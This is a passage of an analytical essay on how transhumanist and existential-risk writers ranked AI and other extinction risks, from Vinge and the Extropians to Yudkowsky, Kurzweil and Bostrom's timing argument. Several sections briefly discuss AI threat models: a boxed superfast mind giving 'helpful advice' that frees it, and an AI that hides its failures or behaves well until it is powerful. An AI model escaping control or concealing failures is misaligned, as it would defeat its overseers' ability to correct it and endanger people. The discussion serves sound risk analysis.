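People who work on AI risk have given higher figures still. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports a 2021 survey of such people. A commenter on it thought their estimates were notably higher than Ord's, but warned that differences in wording make most such estimates hard to compare. There is also a selection effect, since people who think AI is safe have less reason to work on AI risk.

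A forecasting tournament brought in people with less of a stake in the subject. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median domain expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, while the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of prediction, put it at 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The experts thought an AI catastrophe about one and a half times as likely as a nuclear one, while the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI one. A good record on short-term questions doesn't prove that someone can forecast extinction, but the result shows that AI's first place depends partly on who is doing the ranking.

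In February 2026, organisers of a summit on existential security surveyed people who planned to attend. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and their answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The median matches Bostrom's minimum, but this is probably a coincidence, because his figure had no end date and covered other outcomes.

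The organisers asked which risks deserved more effort, but did not ask for a ranking by cause. Of the respondents, 73 per cent wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, while on average they leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by AI itself. A seizure of power by people using AI resembles one of Bostrom's shrieks, in which a small group controls the first superintelligence. The answers concern where more effort would help, so they don't show that respondents thought a takeover by people more likely than one by AI.

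### Why AI rose and nanotechnology fell

AI rose in the rankings partly because people came to expect the singularity sooner. The median guess for its date was 2080 in the 2011 LessWrong survey and 2040 in the forum's 2023 survey. The rapid improvement of language models gave people a reason to expect it earlier. Most of these risk forecasts stop at 2100, so the earlier date leaves sixty years instead of twenty in which a superintelligence could cause a disaster. The estimated risk by 2100 could therefore have gone up even if nobody had changed their mind about how dangerous a superintelligence would be.

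AI also ranks higher when the question is about extinction. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* summarises several thousand forecasts as they stood in September 2023. A "catastrophe" there means that the human population falls by at least 10 per cent within five years, and "near extinction" means that it also falls by at least 95 per cent within twenty-five:

| Cause | Near extinction by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
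|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3.39% | 6.16% |
| Engineered pathogens and other biotechnology | 0.07% | 1.52% |
| Nuclear war | 0.06% | 2.86% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The forecasters thought AI was about twice as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, but more than fifty times as likely to cause near extinction. The larger gap for near extinction makes sense if they expected a nuclear war to leave survivors in remote places and a hostile superintelligence to track survivors down. Ranking risks by expected deaths over the next decade might produce a quite different order.

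Nanotechnology's fall in the rankings is harder to explain. The simplest explanation is that nobody has built self-copying robots. Bostrom's argument that attacking with them would be easier than defending against them is about as good as it was in 2002. But it gives little idea of when they will arrive, and two decades without them are some reason to expect a longer wait.

Forecasters may also have counted some of the danger from nanobots under AI. In Bostrom's upload scenario, a superhuman upload could rapidly perfect designs for nanotechnology. Forecasters who expect superintelligence to come first may count a later nanobot attack as an AI disaster. The 0.01 per cent in the table therefore doesn't show that forecasters think nanobots are harmless.

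Not everyone has dropped nanotechnology. An undated website called *Existential Risk* names nanotechnology weapons, synthetic biology and machine superintelligence as its leading examples of existential risk. Its next sentence lists nuclear arms races and climate change among risks that "might also" be significant.

### The dispute over climate change

Climate change ranks low mostly because the lists rank threats by how likely they are to cause an existential catastrophe. Bostrom classes moderate global warming as an endurable risk. His list of "bangs", or sudden disasters that would cause extinction, includes warming only in its runaway form, in which each rise in temperature would cause a further rise until the Earth became something like Venus. Someone can therefore expect climate change to kill millions of people and still rank it last.

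The evidence since 2002 has made the worst cases of climate change look less likely. Emissions are now well below the most extreme of the standard scenarios. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has also narrowed its likely range for the warming expected if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C. It still puts the chance of more than 5 °C at about 5 per cent. That much warming would be very bad, but the evidence is far from showing that it would kill everyone.

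Still, some of the low figures result from how the question defined a disaster. The 2023 forecasts counted one only if at least a tenth of humanity died within five years. A century of failed harvests and shrinking populations might never meet that threshold, however many people died in total. The 0.00 per cent for climate change therefore covers only sudden collapse, which few people who worry about the climate expect.

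Bostrom also seems to treat warming more leniently than nuclear war. He counts nuclear war as an existential risk partly because nobody can be sure that it wouldn't exterminate humankind. For runaway warming, he hopes that technology will arrive in time. He could hope the same for defences against nanobots, but there he expects a period of vulnerability. He may be right, since warming is slow and a nanobot attack would be fast, but he doesn't make that argument in his short entry on warming.

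A more serious objection is that climate change could make other disasters more likely. Droughts and migration might help start a war, and a damaged environment could make it harder for survivors to rebuild. Bostrom recognises the second possibility in his entry on ecological destruction, but he lists that entry under crunches, so it doesn't affect where warming ranks among the bangs. The same problem arises for any list that assigns each disaster to a single cause. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have made a broader critique of the field's methods.

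If the risk of extinction from nuclear war is 1 per cent, the median in the 2008 survey, and climate change raises it by a tenth, this indirect effect adds 0.1 percentage points, as much as Ord's whole estimate for climate change. Including it would double his climate figure to 0.2 per cent, which is still one-fiftieth of his figure for AI. To come near the top of the ranking, climate change would have to increase several large risks at once, or one of them a great deal. That is possible, but it needs an argument for each risk, and it is not obvious how warming would make programmers more likely to give a superintelligence the wrong goals.

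Many people do rank environmental dangers higher. Several participants in the 2008 survey added climate-induced disasters when Sandberg and Bostrom invited other suggestions. In LessWrong's 2012 survey, environmental collapse came second with 14.5 per cent of the vote, just ahead of AI. The gap was wider in a 2023 YouGov poll of the general public, which let people choose up to three likely causes of extinction. In that poll, 55 per cent picked nuclear war, 38 per cent picked climate change and about 17 per cent picked AI or robots.

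## How transhumanist views of the singularity formed and divided

AI took about twenty years to reach the top of the rankings, but the fear behind its rise is older than the rankings. Vinge named human extinction as a possible result of the singularity in 1993, and most of the writers who followed him accepted that possibility. They disagreed about how likely extinction was, how suddenly the singularity would come, and whether anyone could steer or stop it.

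### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Programmers might build a computer that "wakes up", a large network might wake up together with its users, people might become so closely linked to their machines that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. He thought the decisive step would probably surprise even the researchers who took it.

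Good had written that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. He argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought the posthuman era could be "pretty bad", with physical extinction one possibility but perhaps not the scariest. Superhuman minds might treat human-level minds as people treat animals, and run them inside machines. Some of these human-level minds would do nothing but process signals, and others would have a one-sided dedication that would now put them in a mental hospital. This treatment of human-level minds would probably count as a "shriek" in Bostrom's later vocabulary.

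Vinge also doubted that anyone could prevent the singularity, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets there first. This is a good argument against a ban in one country, but it is weaker when extended, as Vinge did, to a world in which every government is in deadly fear of the result. A frightened government would break an agreement mainly if it suspected its rivals of cheating, so the agreement's success would depend largely on whether rivals could check on one another.

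Vinge was no more hopeful about safeguards. In his example, you are locked in a house and can communicate only with masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. He had little doubt that within some years of your own time you would think of "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Ten years of your thought would take about five minutes on the masters' clock. But speed helps less than this suggests, because a reply that takes the masters five minutes would take ten years to reach you. You could plan at great length but would learn very little about whether the plan was working.

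Vinge also considered building rules into the machine as a safeguard, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would then favour the dangerous models. His arguments against rules and bans both assume that nobody can restrain this competition.

Vinge acknowledged that the singularity might never happen. At a workshop in 1992, a minority of participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, so the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, closing the smaller gap would take about fifteen years and closing the larger one about fifty. Vinge thought hardware progress might level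 off before closing the larger gap, because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work. The result would look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Bostrom later listed a very similar outcome, technological arrest, as an existential disaster.

Vinge thought that even if the singularity was inevitable, people could still influence how it began. He recommended more work on using machines to make people smarter, which he called intelligence amplification. For example, he suggested that chess tournaments admit teams of humans and computers. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building a mind from scratch, because human brains have already solved the hardest problems.

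### The Extropians' debate

The Extropians were enthusiastic about becoming posthuman, but this did not commit them to a sudden singularity. Max More expected new species to branch off from *Homo sapiens*, yet he doubted that there would be a sudden singularity. *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bell and Taillandier's history of transhumanist political thought, describes most Extropians as libertarians who wanted markets to replace the state. More's colleague Tom Morrow proposed founding a stateless community called Extropia in international waters.

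The doubts came out in a debate that the economist Robin Hanson organised in 1998. According to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians' mailing list for two weeks in September. The movement's online magazine published the comments, and Chislenko (1998), who had contributed to the debate, introduced the singularity there as an interesting Extropian concept that was also "highly controversial".

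More questioned two steps in the argument, starting with the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. He pointed out that plenty of human-level intelligences already exist and that cognitive scientists have not managed to make them much smarter. He also argued that a machine that thought like a person but faster would still have a limited imagination and would have to wait for experiments to finish.

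He had stronger doubts about the step from superintelligence to a transformed world. A superintelligence would need money, equipment and the cooperation of people and companies, so it would have to work mostly at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved. More therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with improvements in intelligence that might take years, decades or even centuries.

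Hanson challenged the mathematics of runaway self-improvement. An engineer might make itself 1 per cent smarter, work 1 per cent faster as a result, and then repeat the task. If the first round takes a month and the task never gets harder, the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 101 months. But if each round is 1 per cent harder than the one before, every round takes a month and the engineer's intelligence doubles only about every six years. Hanson thought the task would get harder, since people usually find the easy improvements first. Better computers had made engineers much more productive for decades without making chips improve any faster.

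Hanson (1998) thought explosive economic growth was possible. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he distinguished a familiar slow mode of growth, in which people's impatience limits investment, from a fast mode, in which only the world's total wealth limits it. Historical trends suggested a switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half. A new technology could bring the switch forward only if it greatly raised the return on investment.

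Most of the arguments were about speed and predictability rather than extinction. Bostrom came closest to the later concern. He imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the matter of the universe into park benches, and said such a machine was possible, though it was hard to see why anyone would choose to build it. Its makers would have to make a serious mistake, of the kind he later included in his 2002 list.

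He also noticed that if the singularity were completely unpredictable, nobody would have a reason to try to improve it. Sandberg similarly worried that people who treated the singularity as a transcendent event tended to see it as destiny, and so to feel helpless.

In *Singularity*, a reply posted to the list, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress and that it would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. These claims are much more modest than the idea of an opaque wall across the future, and they don't require a sudden change, so More could have accepted both. However, More's objections don't show that superintelligence would be safe. People would still have to deal with a machine that had the wrong goals, even if a slow surge gave them longer to notice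 the problem.

### Yudkowsky's reversal

Yudkowsky began as one of the most impatient writers in the movement. In *Sites*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a new essay, "Staring into the Singularity". It offered an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He said the essay was meant to emphasize how incomprehensible smarter minds would be and how futile it was to discuss life after the singularity.

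Four years later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) tried to set out the technologies and work needed to create a smarter-than-human intelligence. He wished readers a "Singularity-promoting read".

The change came soon afterwards, when Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, treated it as an open question whether a smarter mind would be helpful or hostile. He analysed how an AI's psychology might differ from a human's and how its designers' choices would affect the difference. His aim was to design a "Friendly" AI, meaning a benevolent one. If people can choose a machine's goals, they can know something about what it will do, so the project didn't fit very well with the claim that life after the singularity was beyond discussion.

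In autobiographical posts from 2008, Yudkowsky described what he thought he had got wrong. As a teenager, he had believed that if anything was truly right, a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover it and act on it. On that view, a badly motivated superintelligence is hardly a danger, and every month of delay is a waste. He began working on how to give an AI good goals as a precaution, in case there was no such morality to discover. He gradually concluded that a mind could be extremely intelligent and still want something worthless, so giving an AI good goals was the whole problem.

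By 2010 the Singularity Institute's purpose had changed accordingly. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky then lost confidence that anyone would solve the problem in time. In 2023 he called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the largest AI systems. Two years later he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Bostrom (2026) argues against long delays, for the sake of people now alive, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He summarises Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal as a global ban, enforced by nations, on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms.

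The treaty would have no end date, but Bostrom reports that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after what he presumes would be a very long delay. They suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help the world through the transition. The eventual goal matters because, under Bostrom's definitions, a ban could be an existential disaster only if it were permanent.

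The plan to enhance people first also dates back to at least the message of 1996, in which Yudkowsky announced a practical guide to raising human intelligence, along with "Algernon's Law". The law holds that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage, since evolution would probably have found it already if it were an advantage. This doesn't rule out engineered geniuses, because a change that would have left an ancestor with less food or fewer children may still be worth having today. Vinge had also suggested making people smarter as an alternative to building a mind from scratch.

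Yudkowsky continued to believe that superintelligence was possible, would be enormously powerful and mattered more than almost anything else. He changed his mind about whether it would have good goals by default, and later about whether anyone could give it good goals in time. His reversal makes it hard to dismiss him as someone who simply dislikes technology, but it isn't evidence that his later views are right.

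The treaty also conflicts directly with Vinge's claim that bans only decide who gets there first. Its coverage of computing infrastructure is meant to address that problem, because a very large data centre is harder to hide than a research programme. But better algorithms reduce the hardware a given system needs, which is presumably why the proposal also covers research on them. That research is much harder for inspectors to detect.

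### Kurzweil's three technologies

Kurzweil shares much of Yudkowsky's early excitement but never changed his view in the same way. In *The Singularity Is Near* he grouped the dangers under genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and counted human-level AI as part of robotics. He considered an engineered virus the most immediate threat and hostile AI the hardest to defend against. He thought no purely technical strategy would work against hostile AI, because a greater intelligence will always find a way round a lesser one's measures.

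He worked out how little time a defender against nanotechnology might have. If the living matter on Earth contains about 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms and a nanobot contains about a million, replacing all of it would take 10³⁹ nanobots. One nanobot could produce that many copies in about 130 doublings, or a little over three and a half hours at 100 seconds per doubling. The real process would be slower because the nanobots would have to travel. But an attacker could first spread a few of them around the world and then activate them all at once, leaving only about fifty doublings, or less than an hour and a half. Nobody could design a defence in that time, so it would already have to be in place.

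The computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in 2000 that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research in all three fields. Kurzweil objected that this would deprive people of cures and wealth, require something like a totalitarian state to enforce, and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. However, he supported narrower restrictions, including guidelines against nanobots that could copy themselves in the natural environment. In 2005 he and Joy jointly criticised the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

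Kurzweil's main proposal was to develop defences faster than weapons. He wanted a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop rapid responses to new viruses, and a worldwide immune system of protective nanobots. Joy objected that this system would itself be dangerous. Kurzweil replied that the human immune system sometimes attacks the body too, but that nobody would choose to be without one.

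He had much less to offer on AI. He hoped that if machines developed step by step in an open market, and merged with the people who used them, they would come to reflect human values. That may work for faults that customers notice and survive, but it gives little protection against a machine that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to do without customers. He had also already said that cleverer technical measures would fail.

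In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his date for the singularity and still expected human-level AI by 2029. He discussed research on aligning AI systems with human intentions and remained cautiously optimistic. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, he said the criterion was too vague to be practical and that those who paused might fall far behind those who did not. Vinge had made a similar point thirty years earlier.

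### The case against slowing down

In a 2010 blog post, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had been the Singularity Institute's director of research, criticized what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that building advanced AI without first proving its design friendly would very probably end the human race. He agreed that advanced AI carried real risks, but said he had never seen a rigorous argument for the stronger claim, and reconstructed one himself to examine it.

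As Goertzel reconstructed the argument, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. An AI with roughly human values might soon drift away from them, because human values are fragile, and a sudden intelligence explosion would leave no time for corrections. Goertzel accepted the point about random minds but thought it irrelevant, since nobody builds an AI by picking one at random. He saw little evidence that roughly human values must collapse, given how much human values have already changed. He thought a sudden explosion was possible but unlikely to begin the moment a machine reached human level. He expected researchers to learn more about safety by building and teaching early systems than by trying to prove theorems about machines that did not exist.

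Much of this depends on whether mistakes appear early, while they are still small. If a system slightly cleverer than its makers fails in a way they can see, they can use Goertzel's method, which is how engineers usually make things safe. If it hides its failures, experiments on weaker systems could be falsely reassuring. Goertzel showed that the institute had not made its case rigorously, but not that the risk was low.

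Goertzel was once more open to delay. In 2012 he asked whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system that would watch over the world and hold back the singularity until people understood it better. By 2015 he was criticising Bostrom's hope for a single coordinating superintelligence, which he called "AI vanguardism", according to Bell and Taillandier. When Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025, he replied that an AI's values would depend on how people built and raised it, and that development should stay open and decentralised.

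Max More first doubted the speed of the singularity and later opposed restrictions on AI. Under his 2004 "proactionary principle", people deciding whether to restrict a technology should weigh the losses from restricting it as carefully as the harm it could cause. In 2023 he argued against pausing AI on similar grounds. This fits what he wrote in 1998, because someone who expects a gradual surge also expects chances to correct mistakes along the way. The principle gives much less guidance about a mistake that nobody would survive, because there would be no chance to correct it.

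Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 among pseudonymous writers on the internet, the best known of whom was later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The writers argued that the physics of energy favours the growth of life and intelligence, and that people should help this process along instead of slowing it down. They also declared no particular loyalty to biological life, so some of them are closer to the writers who would welcome replacement by machines than to More.

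The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the movement a larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which listed Verdon's pseudonym among its patron saints. Document Journal's *The myth of Silicon Valley messiahs and the rise of TESCREALism* (2024) reports that Andreessen believes more technology can solve any material problem, whether nature or technology caused it. He expects markets and technology to drive an "upward spiral" of endless growth. In another 2023 essay, he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error, arguing that AI is not alive and has no goals of its own.

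Andreessen's argument is weaker than it sounds, because a machine need not be alive to kill people. Bostrom's solar-system calculator kills them because it is carrying out a badly chosen task, not because it hates anyone or wants to survive for its own sake. Andreessen could have argued that such machines are unlikely, as Goertzel did, but calling the danger a category error doesn't address how likely they are.

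Andreessen isn't clearly a transhumanist by the usual tests, and the e/acc writers explicitly contrasted themselves with transhumanism. But some transhumanists were uncomfortable with the language of risk well before 2022. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which Bostrom co-founded, the sociologist Steve Fuller called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". He objected that Bostrom treats risk as a threat.

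### From expansion to threat

The political historian Apolline Taillandier relates these disagreements to older arguments within liberalism. In *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), she studied mainly American writing since the 1960s on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence, and found three pictures of the posthuman future, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. She also found three ideas of what moves history forward: the unlimited liberty of individuals who remake themselves with technology, the market's ability to organise knowledge, and the rational adding-up of individual interests over the long term.

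The pictures and the ideas seem to match in that order. If so, a Promethean future is one that bold individuals make for themselves, a spontaneous future emerges from many people trading and experimenting, and a scalar future is one that someone calculates and compares by size. The first two would fit More, whose Surge is a good example of change that comes through the market. The third fits Bostrom's estimates of how many lives the future could hold.

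This helps to explain why transhumanists saw the same machine so differently. Those who trust the market see a global ban as a threat to the process that produces progress, while those who add up interests over millions of years see a small chance of extinction as an immense loss. Both groups can want posthumans to exist. Taillandier's *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* describes a similar range of pictures of the posthuman, from libertarian through liberal to conservative. Its themes include revolutionary change, gradual progress through the ethical use of enhancement, and the reduction of existential risk to preserve intelligence and civilisation. "Conservative" here fits the idea of protecting what already exists until the danger has passed, even though these transhumanists also hope to colonise the galaxy.

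Bell and Taillandier trace the same change through politics and institutions. Max More wanted no state, while Bostrom wanted states and companies to coordinate against risks that markets give little incentive to reduce. Bostrom argued that people cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster that kills everyone, and that preventing one could justify overriding a country's sovereignty. The World Transhumanist Association sought academic respectability, which Bostrom's institute at Oxford helped it gain. Bell and Taillandier also report that philanthropic work influenced by these ideas led to more than $300 million of investment in AI safety from 2015.

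Institutions and money probably explain much of how the idea of existential risk spread, but they explain less about why individuals adopted it. Yudkowsky changed his mind mainly about whether intelligence brings good values with it, years before there was much money in AI safety. The movement seems to have held both views of the future, as threat and as expansion, for a long time before some members took sides. Vinge included both in a 1993 essay, and Andreessen was promoting expansion thirty years later. James Hughes, another founder of IEET, wrote in 2010 that transhumanists were torn between faith in inevitable progress and awareness that humanity may not have a future.

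### The latest positions

These writers did not all address the same question, since More doubted only a sudden singularity and Andreessen writes about growth rather than superhuman minds. The table gives each writer's most recent position and the year he stated it.

| Writer | Is the singularity likely? | Is extinction a serious outcome? | Hasten, delay or stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge (1993, 1998) | Yes, if it is possible at all | Yes, and some outcomes may be worse | Nobody can stop it, but people may be able to guide how it begins |
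| More (1998, 2023) | Superintelligence is likely, a sudden singularity is not | Not serious enough to justify a pause | Continue, and count the costs of any restriction |
| Kurzweil (2024) | Yes, around 2045 | Yes, but he expects people to avoid it | Continue, and build defences |
| Goertzel (2025) | Yes | Possible, but not the default result | Continue in an open and decentralised way |
| Andreessen (2023) | Expects endless growth | No | Hasten |
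| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Yes, unless governments prevent it | Almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods | Stop now by treaty, and perhaps build it much later |

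## The argument that superintelligence would reduce other risks

Several of the writers who opposed slowing down thought the danger from superintelligence was small. Bostrom thought it was serious and wanted superintelligence early anyway, because it could protect humanity from other disasters on his list. The argument takes up one paragraph near the end of his 2002 paper, and has three premises and a conclusion:

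1. Humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, whatever anyone does.
2. Superintelligence would help to reduce a broad range of other risks.
3. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence.
4. Therefore, superintelligence should come early.

Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could help by advising people on policy and by speeding up progress in nanotechnology. He expected faster progress to shorten the dangerous interval between the first destructive nanobots and an adequate defence against them.

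Because of the third premise, the order in which the two technologies arrive matters. Suppose nanotechnology has a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 10 per cent chance, and that a working superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance of survival is 85.5 per cent. If superintelligence comes first, the chance is 90 per cent. Putting nanotechnology first would make sense only if it cut the risk from superintelligence to about 5 per cent.

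Bostrom allows one possible exception. Nanotechnology would make it much easier to upload minds, so someone who thinks uploads are the safer route to superintelligence might want nanotechnology first. But he also ranks takeover by an enhanced upload first among the shrieks, so this route has serious dangers too.

"Early" could mean "soon" or "before nanotechnology". If mature nanotechnology is fifty years away, superintelligence could come first without anyone hurrying. The argument therefore gives less reason to hurry now that forecasters worry little about nanobots, unless another danger, such as engineered viruses, takes their place.

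### Differential technological development

The argument is part of a more general policy that Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies.

Bostrom thinks it is probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology is a nanobot that copies itself in the wild. People have more influence over how fast technologies arrive, and in what order, than over whether they arrive. In biotechnology, for example, Bostrom would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He considers work neutral for security if it helps attackers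 and defenders equally, unless a responsible country does it and gains a lead over its enemies.

Superintelligence is hard to place in this scheme because it is dangerous but could also protect against other risks. Bostrom puts it among the technologies to promote, along with intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance. He admits in a footnote that enhancement could help "evil persons" and that dictators could use surveillance, but he thinks these technologies are worth promoting on balance.

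John von Neumann wrote in a 1955 article, quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), that any division of a field into useful and harmful subjects "would probably diffuse into nothing in a decade". This is a good objection to a permanent separation, but differential development needs only a head start, and ten years might be long enough to develop a vaccine or install sensors.

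A head start is less useful against dangers that nobody has foreseen. In *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, Verdoux (2009), a name used by the philosopher Phil Torres, argues that differential development might protect people from known threats such as runaway nanobots, but that technologies also do harm their designers never considered. Verdoux asks what the "global warming" of nanotechnology will be. Bostrom's best reply is probably that a superintelligence would be a general-purpose defence, so people could build it without knowing what they would need it for.

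### The timing model

The 2002 paper does not say how early is early enough. Bostrom (2026) credits Binder (2021) with a simple model of the trade-off between two kinds of risk. Transition risk is the one-off chance that creating superintelligence ends in catastrophe. Background risk is the chance of catastrophe from all other causes, which builds up each year until superintelligence exists.

Let *h* be the background risk per year, *P*₀ the transition risk if someone launches a superintelligence today, and *k* the yearly rate at which safety work reduces that risk. If the launch comes after *t* years, humanity must first survive the wait, with probability e⁻ʰᵗ, and then survive the launch. The model assumes that a successful launch ends background risk for good, so the overall chance of survival is:

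*S*(*t*) = e⁻ʰᵗ × (1 − *P*₀e⁻ᵏᵗ)

Write *P* for the transition risk that remains at time *t*. Waiting slightly longer reduces it at the rate *kP*. But it also exposes humanity to a background disaster at the rate *h*, and this is a loss only in the cases where the launch would have succeeded, a fraction 1 − *P*. The best moment comes when the gain equals the loss:

*kP* = *h*(1 − *P*), so *P* = *h*/(*h* + *k*)

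If transition risk is above this threshold, it is better to wait. If it is already below the threshold, it is better to launch at once. The numbers in this table are illustrations of the mechanism, not estimates:

| *h* | *k* | *P*₀ | Threshold | Best wait | Survival if launch is immediate | Survival with the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 4.8% | 37 years | 90% | 91.8% |
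| 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 20% | None | 90% | 90% |
| 0.05% | 2% | 10% | 2.4% | 71 years | 90% | 94.2% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 10% | 1.0% | 23 years | 90% | 96.7% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 50% | 4.8% | 118 years | 50% | 84.7% |

In the first row, waiting 37 years raises the chance of survival by less than two percentage points. If background risk were 0.5 per cent a year, as in the second row, the same wait would cut the chance of survival from 90 to 79 per cent. Launching too early therefore looks like a safer mistake than waiting too long, but only because transition risk starts at 10 per cent. If it starts at 50 per cent, as in the last row, the chance of survival is almost 35 percentage points lower with an immediate launch than with waiting.

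Toby Ord's estimates suggest a background risk closer to the first row than the second. Subtracting AI's ten percentage points from his total of one in six leaves just under 7 per cent a century, or about 0.07 per cent a year. A risk of 0.5 per cent a year would add up to almost 40 per cent over a century.

A post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell used a simple model based on the 2008 Oxford survey and found that faster AI could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks. But the result depended heavily on quantities that are very hard to estimate. The table has the same problem, since someone who is unsure whether transition risk is 10 or 50 per cent can't learn from the model whether to hurry.

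The rate of safety progress, *k*, also depends on what people do while they wait. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes two benefits of going slowly: people learn how dangerous a technology is, and they gain time to make it safer. A pause that stopped safety researchers from studying capable systems might provide little of either benefit.

If *k* were zero, an immediate launch would be the best choice in the model at any transition risk below 100 per cent, because a constant background risk is certain to destroy humanity eventually. That conclusion is hard to accept when the transition risk is 99 per cent. It follows from assuming that neither the machine nor the rest of the world can ever be made safer.

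Background risk might also change. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that other new technologies, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, would bring large one-off risks. It suggests that delaying AI by another year may reduce total risk, but that delaying it by centuries probably would not, because safety research would have diminishing returns and someone might create one of the other technologies in the meantime.

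The scenario in the first row of the table can be extended to include a nanotechnology that arrives in year 20 and has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone unless a superintelligence already exists. Waiting the full 37 years then gives an 87.2 per cent chance of survival, while launching just before year 20 gives 91.4 per cent. This example adds a date to Bostrom's argument about order, and supports waiting almost twenty years.

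People could also reduce background risk directly, and Bostrom recommends several ways to do so, including tracking asteroids, stockpiling antidotes and reducing the danger of nuclear war. If such measures halved the background risk in the first row, the best wait would rise from 37 to 71 years. His case for early superintelligence therefore weakens as these measures succeed.

The model maximises humanity's chance of survival and leaves out the harm delay would do to people alive today, which is a separate reason for haste.

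### Whether superintelligence is unavoidable

Bostrom's first premise is that humanity must face superintelligence eventually. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) objects that people do not invent everything they could, or use everything they invent. Its examples are Mesoamerican civilisations and the wheel, China and phonetic alphabets, and Europeans and ice in drinks.

These examples are not much like superintelligence. Verdoux notes that the landscape of Mesoamerica did not suit wheeled transport, so people there gave up little by doing without it. A superintelligence could bring its owner enormous wealth and power. The 2023 paper also mentions more relevant cases, in which people invented technologies and then held them back because of safety concerns or taboos.

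In *Which Future?* (2026), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, makes a more general case against inevitability. He argues that the number of possible technologies grows so fast that people will never invent most of them. This is probably true of particular designs, but many different designs might provide superintelligence, and some of the world's richest companies are looking for one that does.

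Bostrom's own account of bans supports a better objection. He was most confident that people would evade a ban when the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. The leading AI systems need very large data centres, so by his criteria a ban on them is more likely to work than a ban on nanobots, at least until better algorithms reduce the hardware they need.

Even if superintelligence is unavoidable, that doesn't mean it should come early. If a ban collapsed after forty years, superintelligence would still arrive, but at almost exactly the best date according to the first row of the table. Bostrom could reply, as Kurzweil did to Joy, that a ban leaves the work to the least responsible people, who may ignore forty years of safety research. The delay would then be worth much less, because the relevant transition risk is that of the first group to launch, not the most careful group.

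### Making better people instead

The philosopher Mark Walker made a similar argument for improving human beings. In a 2009 essay quoted in First Things' *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?*, he claimed that "creating posthumans is our best bet for avoiding harm". He accepted that this might be a very dangerous experiment, but thought that a future with only humans would probably end in extinction.

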